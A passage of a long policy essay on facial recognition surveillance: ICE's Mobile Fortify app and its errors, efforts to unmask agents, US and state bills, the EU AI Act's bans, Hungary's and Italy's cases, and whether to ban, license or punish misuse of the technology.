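Illinois and Chicago, which sued the government in January 2026 over its immigration operations, said agents had used the app more than 100,000 times. No public figures show how often it was wrong. If 20,000 of those scans were of people who weren't in the gallery, and 3 in 1,000 gave a false match, the rate NIST uses to compare vendors, then 60 scans would have returned somebody else's name, and possibly somebody else's deportation order. The real rate could be lower if the government uses a strict threshold, or higher because agents photograph people who are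 frightened, moving or looking away.

At least one error is on record. In January 2026, 404 Media reported testimony that an agent had twice scanned a woman detained in Oregon, and that the app had returned two different names, neither of them hers. An agent who gets two names for the same face should at least stop and ask for documents.

ICE may be telling its agents to do the opposite. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told his committee that they consider a match "definitive" and that an agent may disregard a birth certificate that contradicts it. If that is accurate, ICE gives a match more weight than any police policy described above does, and it does so in street conditions, where the software is least reliable.

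### The government's legal case

The Department of Homeland Security, which includes both agencies, calls Mobile Fortify a lawful tool with a deliberately high matching threshold, and says it searches only limited immigration records. Under federal law, immigration officers do not need a warrant to question anyone they believe to be a foreigner about their right to be in the country. The government can also argue that anyone in the street can see a person's face, and that American courts do not generally treat photographing someone in public as a search.

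These arguments support taking the photograph more strongly than they support stopping the person or searching a database for the face. Officers need reasonable suspicion to hold someone even briefly, and holding a person still for a scan goes further than taking a picture in passing. In September 2025 the Supreme Court made such stops easier by suspending an order that had barred agents in Los Angeles from relying only on factors such as apparent ethnicity, language and type of work. But the ruling did not concern facial recognition, and the Court has never decided whether checking a passer-by's face against millions of records counts as a search that needs a warrant.

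CBP is extending facial recognition to all foreign travellers at air, land and sea crossings during 2026, according to Mills, who also cites a Congressional Research Service report from May that found no comprehensive federal rules. In June, Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech To Thousands* (2026) criticised a plan to share ICE's software with local police officers. The Department of Homeland Security has also proposed developing smart glasses with biometric identification, which may be harder to notice than an agent raising a phone. Office of Sen. Jeff Merkley's *Senators Markey, Merkley, Colleagues Sound the Alarm on Homeland Security Proposal* opposes the glasses as a way to intimidate critics.

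In February 2026, four Democrats introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which would ban ICE and CBP from using facial recognition and make them delete the data they hold. Individuals and state attorneys general could seek civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026). The bill had not become law by early December.

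### Naming the agents

Members of the public have used the same technology to identify police officers. In 2020 Christopher Howell, a protester in Portland, was building software to recognise officers who had covered their name tags. Portland's ban on the technology did not stop him, because it applied to the city and businesses but not to individuals. In 2025 the artist Kyle McDonald launched a website that compares a photo of a Los Angeles police officer with official portraits that the city had released under public records law.

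Immigration agents are harder to identify because many wear masks. Dominick Skinner, an activist based in the Netherlands, told *Politico* in August 2025 that volunteers had identified at least 20 masked agents. The volunteers used an AI program to draw the hidden part of each face, then searched for the resulting image on PimEyes.

Using AI to remove a mask from a photo is an unreliable way to identify someone, because the program invents whatever the mask covers. After an ICE agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, people circulated AI images of the agent without his mask and named him as Steve Grove. His name was Jonathan Ross. Strangers harassed at least two men called Grove, one of them the publisher of the city's main newspaper. As in Detroit, people identified the wrong person from a picture, but this picture was worse and nobody was responsible for checking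 it.

The case for naming agents is that people cannot complain about, sue or prosecute someone they cannot identify. A victim of an unlawful arrest may have only a video of a man in a mask. The case against is that a name easily leads to an agent's home address and children. In September 2025 federal prosecutors charged three women with following an ICE agent home in Los Angeles and broadcasting his address. They followed him by car and did not use facial recognition, but a face search would have made finding his home easier.

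The government's evidence of danger to ICE officers is weaker than its language suggests. Homeland Security said in 2025 that assaults on ICE officers had risen by more than 1,000%. Colorado Public Radio analyzed court records and found that charges for assaulting federal officers had risen by about 25%. The two figures measure different things, since charges can miss real assaults, but the size of the gap still needs explaining.

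In Congress, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn's Protecting Law Enforcement from Doxxing Act would set a prison term of up to five years for publishing a federal officer's name in order to obstruct an investigation or immigration operation. A bill from Democratic senators, the VISIBLE Act, would require immigration agents to show their agency and a name or badge number, and bar them from wearing most masks.

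Some states and cities have tried to impose similar rules. California banned most officers from wearing masks, but in February 2026 a federal judge blocked the state from applying the ban to federal agents because the law exempted state police. Law360's *Feds Win Bid To Pause Philly's ICE Agent Unmasking, ID Law* reports that another judge paused a Philadelphia law requiring federal agents to unmask and display badges, finding that it probably interfered unconstitutionally with the federal government's work.

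A visible badge number is the best compromise. It lets a victim make a complaint without learning where the agent lives, and it would remove the most legitimate reason for searching for the agent's face on PimEyes.

### The federal moratorium bill

On 25 September 2026 five Democrats reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. It would ban every federal agency from using software that identifies people by their face, voice, gait or similar features, and from spending federal money on it. The ban would last until Congress passed a law lifting it.

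Under the bill, courts could not admit information that an agency obtained in violation of the ban. People whose data an agency used unlawfully could sue, and so could state attorneys general, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026).

Congress cannot order state and local police to stop using a technology, but it can attach conditions to the money it gives them. The bill would withhold certain federal grants, including some for law enforcement, from any state or local government that did not adopt a similar moratorium. San Francisco could probably qualify with its existing ban, but Detroit could not because it still uses the technology, although its rules are among the strictest of any city that does.

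The exceptions are narrow. The Lobby News' *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2023*, a summary of an earlier version, explains that Congress could authorise a particular use only if it named the agency and required audits. Unlawfully obtained information would be admissible only in a case about a violation of the Act itself. Earlier versions also did not cover fingerprints and let NIST continue its testing. The bill regulates governments, so Clearview could still collect photographs and PimEyes could still sell searches.

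The ban makes no exception for serious crime. The investigator who found a child abuser in the background of an Instagram picture in 2019 worked for a branch of ICE. Either this bill or the narrower ICE one would have made his search illegal unless Congress had already approved such searches. The bill would be better with an exception already in it. Supporters can reply that a moratorium would force Congress to write proper rules, including one for cases like his, but Congress rarely passes privacy laws, and children could be harmed if it failed to act.

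The bill has little chance of passing for now. Nextgov's *Lawmakers Renew Effort to Ban Federal Agencies from Using Facial Recognition Tech* (2021) lists much the same sponsors for the 2021 version. The 2020 version never left committee, and the House's 2023 version stalled after referral to two committees. All the sponsors IANS names in 2026 are Democrats, and the president, whose agents rely on Mobile Fortify, could veto the bill. The Security Industry Association, which represents manufacturers, opposed an earlier version, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Federal Ban on Facial Recognition Reintroduced; SIA Opposes, Speaks Out*. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

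### Warrants and corroboration in the states

Several states let the police use facial recognition but make them justify it. Montana has required a warrant for most searches since 2023 and allows them only for serious crimes. Maine's 2021 law requires probable cause to believe that the unidentified person committed a serious crime. Massachusetts requires a court order, but police can get one by showing that the search is relevant to a criminal investigation, which is much easier than showing probable cause.

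Requiring a warrant prevents personal searches like those of the Clearview user in Evansville, but it would not have helped Robert Williams. A judge would readily have approved a search for a man filmed stealing watches, and everything that went wrong in Williams's case happened after the search.

Rules on corroboration apply after the software returns a match. Maryland's 2024 law says that a match cannot be the only basis for an arrest. David Rocah of the ACLU of Maryland says mistakes like the arrest of Kimberlee Williams happen because the state doesn't specify what further investigation police must do. Her arrest came three years before the law, so it can't show that the law has failed, but his criticism of the wording is right. A detective could claim to have satisfied a vague rule by comparing the two photographs himself, as the police did in her case. According to Yu and Wessler, Indiana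 has copied Detroit's approach, under which a match plus a photo line-up is not enough for a warrant.

The best state law would require both a warrant before the search and evidence unrelated to the person's appearance before an arrest or a line-up. It should also make police tell the court and the defendant that they used facial recognition. Florence's police already had a policy that a match was only a lead, as Osorio points out in the complaint, and Detroit's report had the same warning in capitals. Officers are more likely to follow such a rule if they could lose the case by ignoring it.

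Other states are still considering bills on facial recognition. Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State* lists four New York bills that would ban its use by police, landlords, schools and businesses open to the public. In New Jersey, police wrongly arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results. A bill there would have the attorney general study how police use the technology and recommend a statewide policy. Janoski's *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (2026) reports that an Assembly committee held a hearing on the bill in October 2026.

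## The European Union's bans on scraping faces and scanning crowds

The American moratorium bill has stalled, but two narrower bans have applied across the European Union's 27 member states since 2 February 2025. Article 5 of the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, forbids building face galleries by untargeted scraping. It also forbids police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions.

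The Act's wording leaves a lot open, so most lawyers start with the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they are the best evidence of how regulators will interpret the Act.

### What counts as scraping

The first ban covers selling, putting into service or using an AI system that creates or expands a facial recognition database through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or security camera footage. For this ban, a database is any collection that software can search for a matching face, even if it is temporary or the owner built it for another purpose.

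The ban covers only untargeted scraping, which the European Commission compares to a vacuum cleaner that sucks up everything. It allows police to collect online pictures of one fugitive, or of a particular group of trafficking victims, because that is targeted. A company can't get round the ban by scraping one group of people after another until it has everybody. The ban also applies even if the company respects websites' requests to keep crawlers out, or if people posted the pictures themselves.

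The guidelines illustrate the ban with an unnamed company, recognizable as Clearview, that collects pictures of faces from Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Venmo, saves the address of each page, and lets customers search the collection with a photograph.

The ban does not cover voice recordings, or collections of faces that developers use only to train or test software without identifying anyone. A company may therefore be able to scrape millions of faces to improve its algorithm without breaking this part of the Act, although the GDPR still applies.

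### Who escapes the scraping ban

A man who uploads a stranger's photograph to PimEyes probably doesn't break the AI Act, because the Act bans building the gallery and he is only searching it. The Act also exempts individuals who act for purely personal reasons from the duties it places on users, much as the GDPR exempts household activities.

PimEyes itself is in a weaker position. It has customers in Germany, and the Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the Union. Its best defence is a passage in which the European Commission discusses a system that receives a picture and searches the internet for that face. The Commission treats this as targeted scraping and doubts whether the matches form a database. But that system starts searching when the user asks, while PimEyes searches a gallery that its crawlers have already filled with the faces of people nobody had asked about,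 so the defence should fail.

The ban may not apply to Clearview at all, although the company is its obvious model. The Act covers a company outside the Union if it sells its system or puts it into service there, or if people use the system's output there. Clearview says it has no European customers. An American company that scrapes Europeans' faces to sell searches to American police arguably does none of those things. The GDPR's rule on monitoring applies more widely, but regulators have not managed to collect their fines.

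A face gallery built before February 2025 is legal under the AI Act if its owner has stopped expanding it by untargeted scraping. Only data protection law then restricts its use. This gap is significant because old photographs stay useful for many years. But the growing totals that PimEyes and Clearview advertise suggest that neither has stopped expanding its gallery.

### What counts as scanning a crowd

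The Act's term for live facial recognition is "real-time remote biometric identification", which also includes software that recognises people by their voice or walk. It does not cover verification, such as comparing a traveller's face with their passport photo.

"Remote" means that people are identified without actively taking part. A passenger who steps up to a ticket gate and looks into its camera is taking part, unlike one who walks under a camera on the station ceiling. Telling people about the camera isn't enough to make them participants, so identification would still be remote with signs like those British police put beside their vans. An officer's body camera counts as remote if it films a whole demonstration.

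"Real-time" includes short delays, because otherwise police could avoid the ban by waiting a minute before each search. The Act doesn't set a limit in minutes, but the European Commission considers a delay significant, and the search no longer "real-time", at least when the person has probably left the place where they were filmed. An officer who secretly photographs somebody with a phone and immediately searches for the face may therefore be breaking the ban.

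Public places include shops, stadiums and concert halls, even if people need a ticket, but not border checkpoints, prisons or websites.

The last condition is that the scanning is done for law enforcement, by the police or on their behalf. The ban therefore covers a shopping centre that scans for shoplifters on police instructions, but not one that does so on its own initiative. It would not have covered Madison Square Garden's scanning for the lawyers on its list either. Private scanning still has to comply with the GDPR, which is much stricter about faceprints than most American law. The guidelines cite a Dutch supermarket that could not legally scan customers for shoplifters, and football clubs in France and Spain that had similar legal problems.

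The ban also covers only the use of live systems, so companies may sell them and cities may install them. In one of the guidelines' examples, police put cameras capable of facial recognition outside places of worship, doctors' offices and venues popular with gay people. The Act allows the installation and prohibits only indiscriminate identification. This is the law's most worrying feature, because people walking past cannot tell whether the software is on.

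### The three exceptions

Police may scan a public place live if it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- They may search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people.
- They may try to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable.
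- They may look for someone suspected or convicted of an offence on a list of 16 kinds of crime, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

The list includes terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, armed robbery, drug trafficking and environmental crime. It does not include burglary, shoplifting or sexual assaults other than rape, though another entry may cover a particular case.

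The European Commission reads these purposes narrowly. In one example, police park a van with cameras outside a football stadium and compare fans with a watchlist of suspected burglars, fraudsters, serious criminals and people of interest to intelligence officers. Some people on the list may have committed crimes that qualify, but the police have no information that any of them will be at the match, so the scanning is illegal. If police had a photograph of a wanted drug trafficker and a reason to expect him at a festival, they could scan the crowd for him.

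The Metropolitan Police's usual method, using a long watchlist at a crime hotspot, would therefore be illegal in the Union. Meeting the condition that British ministers have proposed, that wanted people *could* be in the area, would not make it legal. The European rule would have prevented many of the Met's arrests, including some for violent offences, and European governments should admit this drawback.

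### Permission for every search

Even a search for a kidnapped child is illegal unless the country has passed its own law to allow such searches. Countries can permit all three purposes, some of them or none. They can also pass stricter rules than the Act's. A police force that wants to scan a crowd then has to do the following:

1. It must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, including those of passers-by, and consider less intrusive methods.
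2. It must register the system in an EU database, in a section closed to the public. In an emergency it can register afterwards.
3. It must get permission for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority. In an emergency it can start first and apply within 24 hours. If the answer is no, it must stop and delete the data and results.
4. It must limit the search to specifically targeted people, for a limited time and in a limited area, which should not normally be a whole city.
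5. It must not take any decision with adverse legal consequences for someone, such as jailing them, on the software's output alone. The Act's general rules for these systems also require two trained people to confirm a match, unless national or EU law treats that as disproportionate.
6. It must notify two national regulators of each use. They send annual reports to the Commission, which publishes combined figures.

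The third condition is the strongest because someone outside the investigation has to agree that the search is necessary, whereas in London a police officer can authorise a deployment. The Commission points out that the EU's Court of Justice, in a case about access to data, refused to treat a prosecutor involved in an investigation as independent.

The Act's public reporting rules are weaker. They require figures on how many requests the authorities approved or refused, but they don't specifically require a count of false alerts, which the Met publishes voluntarily. A European government could follow every reporting rule without disclosing how often its police stopped the wrong person.

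### Looser rules for recordings

The Act does not ban retrospective searches. It classes them as "high-risk", which means they are legal under certain conditions.

Under Article 26, police searching for a suspect must ask a court or an administrative authority for approval, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They can search in connection with any criminal offence, not only the 16 kinds on the list. They may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, the threat of one or a missing person, and they may not base a decision that harms someone on the match alone.

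Police do not need approval to make the first identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. This exception covers the most common kind of search, in which police have a picture of an unknown thief and want a name. Detroit's search for the man who stole five watches would probably have qualified, so the rule on approval would not have helped Robert Williams. The rule against relying on a match alone might have helped him, if a judge had understood that the line-up was not independent evidence.

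The usual reason for treating recordings more leniently is that officers have time to check a match before they act. This makes wrongful stops less of a concern but doesn't prevent tracking. A search of stored footage can show everywhere someone went for as far back as the cameras' owner has kept recordings, while a live search shows only where they are now.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Padella (2026), in *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia*, reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them until December 2027. Until then, police searching recordings must mainly follow data protection law and their own country's rules. The two bans remain in force.

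### How the compromise came about

The Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, restricted live scanning by police, with exceptions, but did not mention galleries of scraped faces. According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), lawmakers later added a ban on these, along with several other bans, and campaign groups played an important part in defending fundamental rights during the negotiations.

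The European Parliament wanted to go much further. Its position, adopted on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, would have banned all live facial recognition in public places, by companies as well as the police. It would have allowed searches of recordings only for serious crimes and with a court's permission. Conservative members tried to restore some exceptions for the police but failed.

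National governments resisted because they regard policing and security as their own responsibility and wanted to use the technology in terrorism and kidnapping cases. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after three days of talks. Parliament kept the ban on scraping. The governments got exceptions for live scanning and looser rules for recordings, and in return they accepted the list of crimes and the requirement for outside permission.

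The governments' best argument concerns the first few hours after an attack. In the guidelines' example, a terrorist kills 12 people at a Christmas market and escapes towards a railway station. Police could use live facial recognition there, and at the stations where the next trains arrive, to find him before he kills anyone else. Under a complete ban, they would have to watch the screens themselves. Few people would risk more deaths to protect the privacy of the other passengers, whose faces the software checks for a fraction of a second.

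Supporters of a complete ban reply that the cameras have to be there before an attack. A government that wants to use the exception will equip its stations in advance, and after that only a legal rule stops it from scanning everyone every day. Moscow used its cameras to help enforce a lockdown and later to find conscripts. A future parliament could add to the list of crimes far more quickly than a city could install 10,000 cameras.

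The compromise seems to set about the right limits on when police may scan crowds, but its limits on what they may build seem too weak. It could have required the software to stay physically disconnected until a court approved a search, with an outside inspector to check. That would have answered much of the objection while still letting police search for a terrorist.

### The banned Pride march in Budapest

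Hungary tested the compromise within weeks. On 18 March 2025 its parliament changed its assembly law to let police ban events that broke the country's restrictions on showing homosexuality to children. The obvious target was Budapest Pride. Anyone who attended a banned event risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and police could use facial recognition to identify them.

A live search for marchers would have been illegal. Attending a banned march is not on the list of 16 crimes, and a €500 fine is far less than a four-year prison sentence. Hungary could have argued that the Act's ban did not apply, because the Act defines law enforcement in terms of criminal offences and Hungarian law treats attendance as a petty offence. That argument is weak because the definition also includes preventing threats to public security, and the Court of Justice does not let a country decide what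 is criminal just by labelling it.

Whether the search would have been live is harder to answer. Hungarian police send pictures to a forensic institute, which compares them with a national gallery of official photographs. If this happened the next day and the fines were sent by post, the search would be retrospective. Rights groups warned that the system might work fast enough to count as live. The Commission's test is whether the person has probably left. A Pride march lasts for hours, so a result that took ten minutes, or even an hour, would often arrive while the marcher was still on the street.

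Police could therefore avoid the ban by waiting until an event was over before identifying the people who attended. The guidelines contain a very similar example, in which police use recordings and social media photographs to identify the organiser of a protest held without notifying the authorities. The European Commission concludes that the AI Act does not prohibit this, but adds in a footnote that it may not meet data protection law's requirement of strict necessity. The footnote cites *Glukhin*, the judgment about the man with the cardboard figure on the Moscow metro. Hungary is still bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, so a fined marcher would have had a strong case under that precedent. But the case could have taken years, too late to help people deciding whether to march in June.

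The mayor of Budapest declared the 2025 Pride march a city event, but the police banned it anyway. More than 100,000 people marched on 28 June, and in July the police announced that they would not penalise those who had attended. No court therefore had to decide whether the police could use face recognition to fine marchers.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had publicly asked Hungary to let the march take place. The Commission said it was examining the new law, but by the day of the march it had not opened legal proceedings against Hungary over facial recognition, and it is not known to have done so since. Failing to act before the march was a mistake, because the threat of identification can keep people at home even if the police never run a search, and a ruling after the event comes too late for them.

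### Italy's decree

The Commission spoke up sooner about Italy, where the government was preparing a decree in the summer of 2026 to let police use the exceptions. On 30 July, a Commission spokesperson said the Union did not want AI to monitor where people go every day and called the rule "a clear ban", according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026). The government replied that it would respect EU law, and a parliamentary committee postponed its vote.

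Ministers approved the decree on 4 August with some changes. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) links the changes to the Commission's warning, but the draft had also caused arguments within the governing coalition, so the warning may not have been the only cause.

Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) explains the main rules. Police can scan a public place to stop a specific and serious threat, or to find missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping. They must build a watchlist for that purpose and delete it when the permission expires. A deputy justice minister said they could not use galleries of pictures collected in bulk from the internet, which would rule out Clearview. Existing security cameras can also get facial recognition software, but police may turn it on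 only after a crime, to identify people who are already suspects.

An earlier draft of Italy's facial recognition decree had a looser clause for places and events with public order concerns. Critics told the Italian parliament that the clause would break the EU's scraping ban, which covers faces taken in bulk from security cameras as well as from websites. The government changed the clause. *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (il Giornale, 2026) lists the new safeguards, including deleting images after seven days and a ban on permanent biometric archives.

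The version that ministers approved still had two problems. Police get permission for preventive scanning from a public prosecutor, although Italian law usually leaves comparable decisions to a judge. Italian prosecutors are independent of the government, but they direct criminal investigations, so the Court of Justice may not consider them neutral enough. In an emergency, the police can start scanning at once and apply within 24 hours. The prosecutor then has another 24 hours to decide, so scanning could go on for two days before anyone outside the police approves it.

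The other problem concerns data from unauthorised searches. The AI Act requires police to delete it all. The August text included an exception but did not specify exactly what it covered, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*.

The decree took effect on 30 September, as NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) had announced. The next day, McConvey reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (2026) that live use had begun and that the EU's rights agency was monitoring the technology's spread. Padella had expected the Commission to formally assess the decree in September. The Commission has not published a decision against Italy.

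### Large fines for some, perhaps none for the police

A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. This lower limit is fair to an ordinary start-up, but it also protects face search engines, which can do great harm with few staff. A face search company with annual sales of €10 million could be fined at most €700,000. The Dutch fine against Clearview under the GDPR was more than 40 times that.

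The ban on live scanning mostly binds police forces, and each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined. A police force that breaks the ban may therefore risk only a court order or the loss of a prosecution. The Commission can take a government to the Court of Justice, but such cases are slow.

Fines have been possible since 2 August 2025. But La Provincia Unica Tv's *Ue* (2026) quotes the Commission's spokesperson saying in July 2026 that the scanning ban would become enforceable "within this year". The Future of Privacy Forum calls supervision highly fragmented because it depends on different national authorities. No regulator had announced a fine under either ban by early December 2026.

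The bans may still have changed behaviour. Czech police switched off a live facial recognition system at Prague airport in August 2025, and campaigners credited the AI Act. A police force with a budget and a legal department often obeys a clear rule without being fined. PimEyes, which has an address in Dubai and did not answer Hamburg's regulator, has much less reason to comply.

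## Whether to punish misuse, license the technology or ban it

The European bans apply to the police and the companies that build face galleries, but not to a man who pays for a search to find a woman he saw on a train. In most countries the main law against him is the stalking law, which legislators wrote for people who follow their victims, telephone them and wait outside their houses. If that law is good enough to deal with such searches, governments could leave face search legal and punish only those who misuse it.

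### What counts as stalking

The American federal stalking offence is section 2261A of Title 18, available in full on GovInfo, the government's publishing service. The offender must intend to kill, injure, harass or intimidate someone, or to put them under surveillance for one of those purposes. His conduct must also put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or cause substantial emotional distress. Attempting to cause such distress is enough, as is conduct that could reasonably be expected to cause it.

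Someone who crosses a state line with that intent can be convicted for a single act on the trip. Someone who uses the post, the phone or the internet is guilty only if they engage in a "course of conduct", which federal law defines as two or more acts with a continuing purpose. The usual maximum sentence is five years if nobody is badly hurt, with up to five more if the victim is under 18. Prosecutors seldom bring this charge. TRAC, a project that compiles federal court records, counted 34 convictions in the 2026 fiscal year up to about March.

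Most American stalkers face state laws instead, and these vary. Alabama's main stalking offence requires a credible threat, according to SPARC's *2023 Compilation of US Stalking Statutes*. The threat can be implied, and the offender need not have meant to carry it out.

In England and Wales, Section 2A of the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, which Parliament added in 2012, makes stalking a crime. The offender must pursue a course of conduct that amounts to harassment, and must know or have reason to know that it does. The Act's examples include following someone, loitering, and watching or spying on them. If the conduct is directed at one person, it must happen on at least two occasions. The *Stalking and Harassment Guide* by Peoplesafe, a British personal-safety company, explains that one threatening comment on social media is not harassment, but a comment followed by a text message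 may be.

### One photograph and one visit

Suppose a man photographs a woman on a train, uploads the picture to PimEyes, finds her name and employer, and waits outside her office one evening. Each step has a different legal position:

1. Taking the photograph is generally legal in both countries.
2. Searching for her face breaks PimEyes's rule that people may search only for themselves, but neither American federal law nor English law makes the search a crime in itself. Under the GDPR he would probably need her explicit consent, unless the exemption for household activities protects him. In Illinois she could try to sue PimEyes under BIPA.
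3. Reading her employer's website is legal.
4. Waiting on a public pavement is legal unless it is part of a course of stalking or harassment.

English prosecutors could argue that watching her on the train and loitering at her office were two occasions. CPS's *Stalking or Harassment*, the official guidance for prosecutors, tells them to consider the victim's whole experience. But the two occasions together have to amount to harassment, and she may never have noticed the camera. American prosecutors could count the upload and the wait as two acts, but they would also have to prove that he meant to harass or intimidate her, and he would say that he wanted to ask her out for a drink.

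Defendants dispute how many acts are enough for a stalking conviction. Prosecutors charged three women who had followed an immigration agent home in Los Angeles. One of them asked the judge to set aside her stalking conviction, arguing that the jury could not reasonably have found a course of conduct.

The man on the train has therefore probably committed no provable crime. If he comes back the next evening, the case becomes much stronger. Requiring repetition is sensible, because a law against waiting outside an office once would also cover people hoping to ask someone out or deliver court papers. But it means that stalking law applies only after a stranger already knows where to find her. English police can act slightly sooner by asking magistrates for a stalking protection order, which does not require a conviction, but they have to know about him first.

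Laws against doxxing do not help her either, because he told nobody what he had found. They target people who publish what they find, like the Russian message board users who exposed women through FindFace. California makes it a misdemeanour to post someone's details online so that others will harass them, and Illinois lets victims sue. A federal doxxing law protects only certain people, such as officials, jurors and witnesses. In the Netherlands, it has been a crime since January 2024 even to obtain someone's personal data in order to frighten them or cause them serious nuisance. The man's search could therefore be an offence there if prosecutors could prove his purpose.

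In Britain, data protection law makes it a crime to knowingly obtain personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it. This offence fits a police officer who looks up a former girlfriend in a police database much better than a man who reads public web pages.

### The argument for a ban

Woodrow Hartzog, the Boston law professor who commented on the I-XRAY glasses, and the philosopher Evan Selinger believe that no set of rules can make face recognition safe. In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018), they called it the "most uniquely dangerous surveillance mechanism ever invented". They have argued for a complete ban since then.

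They start from what they call obscurity. Strangers could always see a woman's face on a train, but identifying her took so much effort that almost nobody tried. *The New York Times* showed how little effort it now takes in a 2019 article, excerpted in Stanford CIS's *We Built an ‘Unbelievable’ (but Legal) Facial Recognition Machine*. Reporters used a commercial service to compare a day of footage from cameras in a Manhattan park with photos taken mostly from local employers' websites. They identified a professor, and the exercise cost about $60. Hartzog told the newspaper that faces are unusual because people can't easily hide them, cameras can capture them from far away, and governments already have them on file with names attached. The philosopher Kaplan adds in *To be a face in the crowd* (2023) that anyone who can put names to video footage can combine it into detailed psychological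 profiles.

This part of the argument is hard to dispute, but faces are only one way to identify people. The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in a *New York Times* essay, *We're Banning Facial Recognition. We're Missing the Point* (2020), that a ban would make no difference if surveillance systems switched to recognising people's phones. He wants rules on identifying people, linking their records and discriminating between them, whatever the method. That is a good reason not to rely on a face ban to stop mass surveillance. The objection has less force for the woman on the train, because a fellow passenger could learn her name from her face but not from her phone, which she could also leave at home.

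*The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* (Selinger and Hartzog, 2019) argues that consent cannot restore obscurity, because people cannot foresee the risks well enough to agree to them and individual choices do not protect a shared interest. If most passengers accept face scanning at a station, the operator will install the cameras, and anyone who refuses has to walk past them or take the bus. The argument is convincing for cameras in public places, but much less so for a phone that checks its owner's face or a blind woman's glasses that recognise ten friends who have all agreed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) would ban government use but allow private use with opt-in consent.

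The argument for a total ban depends most on the claim that limited uses of the technology lead to wider ones. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), which Hartzog and Selinger wrote with Johanna Gunawan, describes how small losses of privacy gradually condition people to being watched. Security cameras, for example, once seemed like the death of privacy and are now common on street corners. In *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog contends that American law speeds this up and makes mass surveillance nearly inevitable. One reason is that legal protection often depends on how much privacy people reasonably expect, so each loss lowers the standard for judging the next. Hartzog and Selinger therefore reject exceptions even for emergencies.

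Supporters of a ban have good evidence that uses spread. Moscow used its cameras to enforce a lockdown and later to find conscripts, and Madison Square Garden used its system to identify dangerous visitors and later lawyers. Gikay (2025), in *Policing Facial Recognition*, reports that live scanning is spreading quickly across Europe, including in Germany. But some uses have shrunk. Facebook deleted more than a billion face templates, the Met removed victims and associates from its watchlists, and Czech police switched off the system at Prague airport. Lawsuits or legislation preceded all three changes, which suggests that rules can limit expansion. The evidence justifies strict limits, but not refusing to use the technology to look for a kidnapped child. That refusal makes sense only if almost any exception will grow until nothing is left of the ban.

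### The argument for conditions

Supporters of conditions would allow useful searches but regulate them. A warrant requirement would stop officers from searching for a former partner, or for everyone at a demonstration. An article in The National Law Review proposes requiring police to show probable cause before they identify a face in a crowd, especially at a political protest. Limits on watchlists would have kept lawyers off Madison Square Garden's list. An audit caught the officer who misused Clearview in Evansville. Accuracy tests can reveal bias, but police would then have to keep the match threshold at which the system passed.

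Licensing would extend this approach to companies. A government could require a licence to sell searches of a database of strangers' faces, and withdraw it from any operator that broke its terms. The licence could require operators to run the live selfie check that PimEyes lacks, keep records of searches, and vet detectives and child-protection groups separately. The man on the train would then probably have to use an unlicensed site for his search.

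The British public's support for facial recognition seems to depend on where and why the police use it. In the Home Office's survey, *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), people accepted live scanning more readily at airports than on residential streets, and most readily for the worst crimes. Respondents who were young, Black, or lesbian, gay or bisexual were more likely than others to oppose police use, so majority support for a rule is poor evidence that it treats those groups fairly.

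Hartzog and Selinger reply, in a passage that Stanford CIS reproduces, that the benefits advertised most require cameras everywhere, and that procedural rules are too weak to control such a system or the incentives to exploit it. They are partly right, because a search for a missing child works better with more cameras. Every success therefore becomes a reason to install more. Conditions on the technology's use also require a government that obeys its own courts, and Moscow's residents do not have one.

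### The argument for punishing only the harm

A third group would keep the technology legal and punish people who misuse it, as Ambrose proposes for most misuse of smart glasses. A stalker does the same harm whether he finds an address through a face search, a private detective or a friend at the bank. Laws about conduct do not go out of date when the software changes, and they still allow journalists and worried parents to use the technology.

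Punishing misuse requires catching the offender, but a face search leaves no trace that the victim can see. This approach also does little against institutions. People in Moscow cannot have the police charged with stalking for following them through the metro, and a shop that bans an innocent woman has not committed stalking.

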